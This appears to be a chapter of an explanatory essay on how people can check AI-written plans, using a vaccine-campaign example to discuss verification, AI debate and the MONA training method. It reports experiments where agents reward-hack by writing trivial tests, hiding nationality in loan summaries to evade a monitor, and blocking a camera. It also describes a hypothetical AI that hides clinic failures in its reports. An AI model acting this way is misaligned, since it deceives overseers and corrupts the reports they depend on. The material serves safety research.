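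Even a finished campaign may not show whether the plan was good. If the agency prepares the plant for a single candidate with a 50% chance of working, and the candidate works, its success doesn't show whether the gamble was wise or reckless.

| Question about the plan | How to check | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Do the steps fit into a year? | Add up their lengths | Immediately, if the estimates are right |
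| Does the shipping schedule cover every clinic on the list? | Compare the two lists | Immediately |
| Is the trial big enough to show that the vaccine works? | Do a statistical calculation | Within hours |
| Can the clinics store the vaccine? | Phone them | Within days, if anyone thinks to ask |
| Does the vaccine protect people? | Run the trial | After five months |
| Will suppliers raise their prices? | Wait for their offers | When the agency needs the vials |
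| Does the vaccine cause very rare injuries? | Follow millions of people | After they have had it |
| Was starting the plant early a good bet? | One campaign can't settle it | Possibly never |

A program or a careful official can answer the first three questions. A plan could pass those checks and still fail on any of the others, and an AI that learns which questions its evaluator can answer has little incentive to do well on the rest.

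### Could people check a decisive plan?

Yudkowsky thinks that people can't check the plans that matter most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that when people can't already carry out a pivotal act themselves, an AI is useful because it has worked out things about the world that they don't know, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, people can't work out everything else the actions would do. If they could fully understand the AI's plan before carrying it out, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked.

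He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were completely accurate, they wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because that depends on physics they haven't discovered. They could build one and feel the air, but trying something out is a good check only when failure does little harm, and a pivotal act changes the world the first time anyone attempts it.

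The argument is weaker for ordinary plans. It requires people to foresee all the effects of a plan, which they never do for their own plans either. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, relying on trials and on years of reports about side effects. The vaccine agency could accept a plan on similar grounds if it could survive the plan's worst plausible errors.

Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, experience of research and development shows that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field. When someone asked for five or ten examples from different fields, he said he expected this to hold nearly everywhere but had worked in only a few fields himself. He later gave everyday cases: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort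 that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

Wentworth disagrees. His best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that the two of them expect such different things from AI because Christiano considers solutions generally easy to verify. When Wentworth adopts that one assumption, most of Christiano's other views seem to follow.

Wentworth begins by objecting to the common use of problems like 3-SAT as evidence that checking is easier than finding. These problems are in NP, which computer scientists define as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. For some other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for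 every possible program, whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that this is true of much simpler things. It is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies. But whoever ordered the pile can ask for a taller one. The vaccine agency's director could likewise send back any plan too convoluted to follow and ask for a plainer one, though some of the rejected plans may have been the best ones.

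Wentworth answered that asking again helps less if the author is trying to deceive, because the author will look for plans that seem clear but aren't. He argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that AI oversight needs a meaningful chance of catching a problem, not certainty. He accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that other people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, and that AI systems could be used to point flaws out.

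They then disagreed about how to tell who was right. Wentworth said that if some flaws were very hard to confirm, people would mostly fail to notice them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has the better argument. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an expert ten or 100 hours to confirm, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. In software, for example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

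The missing freezers are the kind of flaw Christiano describes, since an official can make a phone call to confirm that they are missing. A warning that the public will stop trusting the agency in month eight is much harder to confirm, even if it is correct. Wentworth also worries about questions that nobody asks. In one of Wentworth's scenarios, a user asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a working design that anyone can easily turn into a bomb. The design passes the user's checks, which cover only what the user asked for.

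### How well can experts judge an idea in advance?

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well judgments of research ideas hold up once someone does the research. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for experiments with language models, and on average had given higher scores to ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent about 103 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea without knowing its source. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Other experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then reviewed the finished papers and code.

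| Source of ideas | Overall score before | Overall score after | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (19 ideas) | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 5.38 | 3.41 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

All scores are out of ten. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on these two measures, and on novelty and excitement. The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

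The reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were too generous. When reviewers read only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they saw results, they noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements and poor choices of measurement. Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for impractical studies. One idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate the results, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money. Six AI ideas had changes of this kind, but excluding them didn't alter the conclusions.

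For most measures, an idea's score before the work was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Like the first group of reviewers, the vaccine agency's director would have to judge a proposal without results. But the study covered only prompting techniques that one person could test within three months, and newer models may propose better ideas. The study is stronger evidence of how hard it is to judge untried ideas than of how good AI's ideas are now.

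### Letting two AIs argue

If people miss flaws in a plan but can confirm them once they are pointed out, another AI could look for the flaws. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems, each rewarded for winning, argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped that a liar would lose because its opponent could keep challenging the weakest part of the lie until the dispute was simple enough for the judge to settle.

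*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One AI writes the code, and the other objects that one function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a step of the trace that relies on a shared library. The first quotes the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company is running a different version. The judge can look up which version is running without reading the rest of the code.

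The same could happen with the vaccine plan. A critic might dispute the delivery step, then delivery to one district, then storage at one clinic, which the judge could check by phoning the clinic. The judge wouldn't have to read much of the debate, either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of the transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very little is enough even for complex tasks.

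### Errors that neither side can find

In tests of debate with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. They call this weakness the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors apart from itself, and argues in two steps that there are none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one step must be false, but the honest debater can't tell the judge which. Anyone who could always tell could find the smaller factor by halving the range about 1,000 times, and factoring a number this large is thought to be practically impossible.

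A judge might see through this trick, because checking that a number isn't prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano found the same pattern in questions about physics, where it was harder to spot. In the method they describe, the dishonest debater defends the wrong answer with a related claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false claims to use as support. An honest argument can be just as long and complicated. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it.

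Suppose the vaccine planner defends its schedule with 1,000 claims, each that a particular shipment will arrive on time. A critic who has studied past campaigns may be confident that at least one essential shipment will be late, without knowing which. In the debate, the critic can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, and a critic of an honest planner could say the same. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of this sort. Experts are often justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out a full argument that a layperson could check.

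### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by hiding an error so well that it can't find the error itself.

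This also rules out some sound arguments. If all 1,000 shipments must arrive and their delays are independent, a 99.9% chance for each gives the whole schedule about a 37% chance of success, while a 99.99% chance for each gives about 90%. The verdict on the plan therefore depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could establish for any one shipment. The method works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities change slightly. An honest prover can always win with a stable argument, but may lose without one even if its plan is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell a sound but unstable argument from a false one. The definition of stability in their original main theorem had an error, which they corrected in a later version.

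Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method for the same class of problems. The critic can either show that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or dispute one of the smaller claims. Suppose the prover argues that a majority of published papers support some assumption, and claims that two-thirds of them do. If there is really no majority, the prover must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the supposedly supportive two-thirds will therefore find a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If the prover claims support from only 50 papers out of 99, a single error would remove the majority. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so it can object that the argument is too sensitive.

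By the same reasoning, a plan with spare capacity is easier to judge. Suppose the planner claims that three vial suppliers will all deliver. If the campaign needs all three and is going to fail for lack of vials, a critic who investigates one at random has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a supplier that won't deliver. If any two would be enough, failure means that at least two suppliers won't deliver, so the critic's chance rises to at least two in three. If the campaign needed all of 30 suppliers, the chance could be as low as one in 30.

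In the new method, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does, whereas the 2025 method guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method for these problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns only verdicts. Doing so would require some knowledge of how people reach their judgments and where they go wrong.

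### Debate with real judges

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

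In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people gained more from debate than most AI judges did. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate on it. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%, while hearing from a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges given no particular starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

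Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic to raise objections, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, as the judge favored longer arguments.

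A debater that wins honestly can still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can tell the truth and follow the rules while pursuing a hidden aim through what it discloses. In a debate about vaccine contracts, for example, a truthful argument could reveal to suppliers the highest price the agency would pay.

The researchers in these experiments could score the judges because they already knew the right answers. The vaccine agency could at least hold a debate on a question whose answer will eventually be known, such as whether the plan will vaccinate 60% of adults within a year. But if the cities alone can supply that 60%, a critic who wants to win the debate has no reason to mention the rural clinics' freezers.

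## Can approving one step at a time replace a written plan?

If a year-long plan is too hard to judge, the vaccine agency could do without one. An AI would propose the next step, an overseer would decide whether it seemed likely to help, and they would repeat this until the campaign ended. Together, the steps would form a plan that nobody had written beforehand.

Choosing among proposals at each step gives the overseer a larger share of the planning than choosing among finished plans. By the earlier count, picking one of eight finished plans supplies three of the vaccine plan's 120 bits, while picking one of eight proposals at each of the 12 steps can supply up to 36, or 30%. The AI still supplies the other 84 by choosing which eight proposals the overseer sees.

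### Acting on approval

In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents," which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximizes *V(a)*, where *V(a)* is that rating. The usual alternative is to give the AI a utility function and let it look for actions that lead to high-scoring outcomes.

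Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage under this rule. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from people who would correct it. An approval-directed agent would hide a problem only if its overseer would rate hiding it highly. If the overseer were careless, the agent would probably just do careless work. But the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the agent's decisions.

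The idea also leads to a small regress. The AI has to make calculations to predict what the overseer would approve of, and someone could ask whether the overseer would approve of each calculation. Christiano's answer was that at the lowest level a program just carries out its next instruction. Like MOLGEN's chain of planners, this chain ends in a mechanism too simple to need a reason for what it does.

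### How MONA trains an agent

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designers wouldn't want. In the multi-step kind, the AI must combine at least two steps to get the reward, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught.

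Let *sₜ* be the situation at step *t*, *aₜ* the agent's action and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the expected value of

*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + γ*r*(*sₜ₊₁*, *aₜ₊₁*) + γ²*r*(*sₜ₊₂*, *aₜ₊₂*) + …

up to the last step, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

*rᴵ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) + *rᴬ*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*),

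where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward for this step and *rᴬ* is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later on.

Under the first formula, a step that achieves nothing by itself is worth taking if it leads to high rewards later, even if no one understands why. Under the second, the agent gets credit for a step's later effects only if the overseer expects the step to help. Both agents can learn to work toward distant results, but the first learns which steps to take from the rewards that follow them, while the second learns which steps the overseer considers promising.

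The approval here is a score given during training, so the finished agent might act without anyone approving its steps. The agency could also have an official approve each step of the real campaign. But if ordinary reinforcement learning had already taught the agent to set up later rewards in ways people don't notice, the official might approve the steps that do this.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards when it chooses a step. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval for that step, for example by making a poor step look good.

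### Writing tests, then code

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings. Both agents received the same rewards, and the only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained each agent ten times. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

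After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the agent's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. An ordinary agent is trained on the total score, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so training pushes it toward trivial tests. The MONA agent's choice of tests is trained only on the first step's score, which is 1 either way. Training therefore favors neither kind of test, and the choice depends on habits the model already had.

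### Reviewing loans

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. In the researchers' synthetic data, the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow predicted that decision only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 point and the other lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

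The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, although the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this agent's performance collapsed, so it must have been using the nationalities. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap. Each result held across five training runs.

The ordinary agent had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that were identical except for nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary for the Welsh applicant called the loan small compared with her income, while the one for the English applicant stressed how little she had left over. In the talk *Optimization around Control*, Farquhar notes that even a person has trouble spotting this without seeing the two summaries side by side.

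In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it, so the monitor hadn't caused the hiding. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a related experiment in which a smaller model learned rules such as approving every Canadian applicant. Its decisions came to depend entirely on such attributes, but it rarely mentioned them in its reasoning. An overseer who approves a step because of the AI's stated reasons may therefore be judging reasons that had little to do with the choice.

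### Moving boxes past a camera

The third setting was a game on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole monitored by a camera, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each move. It would score 0.94 if it pushed in one box in six moves. It would score 1.85 if it first blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both, taking 15 moves in total.

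Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the MONA agent did the task less reliably. An agent then had to look several steps ahead to do well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from the data that the DeepMind team released for a version using neural networks, along with a new experiment:

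| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is Heath's own result. The overseer was a pair of simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended behavior and hacking. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's configurations were run only once. An agent that can barely do the task also has little chance to hack it, so the zero is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

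The researchers produced the perfect forecasts by first computing the best way to push in exactly one box, then scoring each move by how well that strategy would do from the resulting position. The overseer had therefore worked out the whole solution before the agent made its first move, and the agent was learning from that plan even though nobody gave it the plan in writing.

### Where the planning goes

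Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to decide whether a step deserves approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How a step earns approval | Who does the planning |
|---|---|
| The overseer can see how they would finish the job themselves from there | The overseer |
| The overseer expects the step to help, assuming the AI carries on | Partly the overseer, partly the AI |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team, expects it to help | Largely the predictor |
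| The overseer finishes the job in an accurate simulation, or in reality | The overseer, but the AI's step can steer them |
| The AI finishes the job in a simulation | The AI |
| The AI finishes the job in reality | The AI, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first option requires the overseer to be able to complete the entire plan, so the director would need to have a plan in mind even if the agency never wrote it down. The researchers think the second option is often the right one, because a step can be easier to judge than to devise. With this option, the overseer does less of the planning and leaves more of the choice to the AI.

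The options near the bottom base approval on results, which brings back the original problem. In another loan experiment, the trained agent wrote summaries, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each one, and approval of the summary depended on how that decision turned out. The agent couldn't agree on a code with its later self, but it still learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. The vaccine agency would run the same risk if it approved steps based on how simulated campaigns ended.

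### Three steps in the vaccine campaign

Suppose the agency trains its AI on many simulated campaigns. The reward for each step is the number of days it moves the reported delivery schedule forward, with no discount for later days. The AI can take or skip each of three optional steps, and skipping scores 0.

| Step | Days gained now | Overseer's forecast | Reported gain later | Ordinary total | MONA total |
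|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start preparing the plant early | −2 | +30 | +30 | +28 | +28 |
| Freeze a blood sample from every trial volunteer | −3 | 0 | +40 | +37 | −3 |
| Replace the clinics' delivery reports with the AI's own summary | −1 | 0 | +20 | +19 | −1 |

Preparing the plant costs two days of staff time, and the overseer can easily see why it is worth doing.

The blood samples seem wasteful until the virus mutates in month eight. Researchers then use them to find the antibody level that protects people, which lets the regulator approve an updated vaccine without another large trial. The overseer didn't foresee this, so the MONA agent doesn't collect the samples. Even if they prove useful in every simulation, the agent won't learn to collect them, because its score never includes the later benefit.

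Replacing the clinics' reports also improves later scores, but only because nobody hears about the clinics that received nothing. The ordinary agent learns this step for the same reason it learns to freeze the samples. An agent trained with MONA learns neither. Nobody can tell a brilliant step from a deceptive one from the scores alone, since each has a small immediate downside and later brings a large reported gain for reasons the overseer didn't predict.

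Before the overseer scores the step, the AI could explain what the samples are for. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that these make single-step reward hacking more likely. The AI might also get the new reporting system approved by explaining how much paperwork it would save the clinics.

Approving each step also doesn't protect against a mistake the overseer shares. An overseer who isn't thinking about cold storage would see choosing the vaccine candidate with the strongest antibody response as progress, even if it needs freezers that clinics don't have. In a discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post introducing the work, also titled *MONA*, one reply describes an AI that clicks on the menu by mistake while booking a restaurant table. The overseer can correct this by approving a click on the "back" button. But by the time rural clinics report that they can't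 store the vaccine, going back could mean repeating a five-month trial.

### The price of an overseer's foresight

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move very hard to learn, because human experts didn't see its point. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, since the rules define winning exactly. In a vaccine campaign, a baffling step that scores well might be brilliant, or it might exploit a flaw in the scoring.

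The loss comes from the overseer's limits. The paper proves that with perfect forecasts, a MONA agent can earn as much reward as the best possible agent. It also proves that if the overseer can correctly predict how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can always choose the best action for the expert to continue from. A MONA agent can therefore outperform its overseer, but it has no incentive to adopt strategies whose benefits the overseer can't recognize.

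Developers can move between the two methods by letting the agent count the rewards of the next few steps. In the box game, looking further ahead generally made agents more capable and more likely to block the camera. Developers must also choose the size of a step, since MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. A step called "deliver the vaccine" would leave nearly the whole campaign to the AI. The researchers advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Somebody therefore has to divide the work before approval can begin, as with bounded tasks.

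In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA didn't recommend it for the AI systems of the time, because they thought developers could usually detect and fix those systems' mistakes. In the discussion of their post, they wrote that the core team had moved on to other work, which leaves the method largely untested on long, realistic jobs.

### When the overseer is an AI

An agent that uses a computer may take far more small actions during training than people could judge. One participant in the discussion suggested having two AI systems argue about which of two possible next steps is better. A human would judge some of these debates, favoring steps that people can understand, and an AI judge would learn to imitate the human. This could work well for steps whose value is easy to explain.

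But for a long campaign, the AI judge would need to forecast a step's effects months ahead. That is much of what a planner does, and the agency would again have to decide whether to trust an AI's view of the whole campaign. Each further overseer in a chain would have to solve the same problem. Relying on the stronger predictor in the researchers' list, a prediction market, is dangerous because traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning the reason for their prediction.

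Another participant suggested keeping a weaker, more trusted AI in charge and training a stronger one to give it advice it approves. The reply was that the outcome depends on how the weaker AI is trained. If developers also train it to get good results, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger AI suggests and stop being a check. If they don't, it can remain a check, but the stronger AI gains nothing by proposing blood samples, because the weaker AI doesn't see what they are for.
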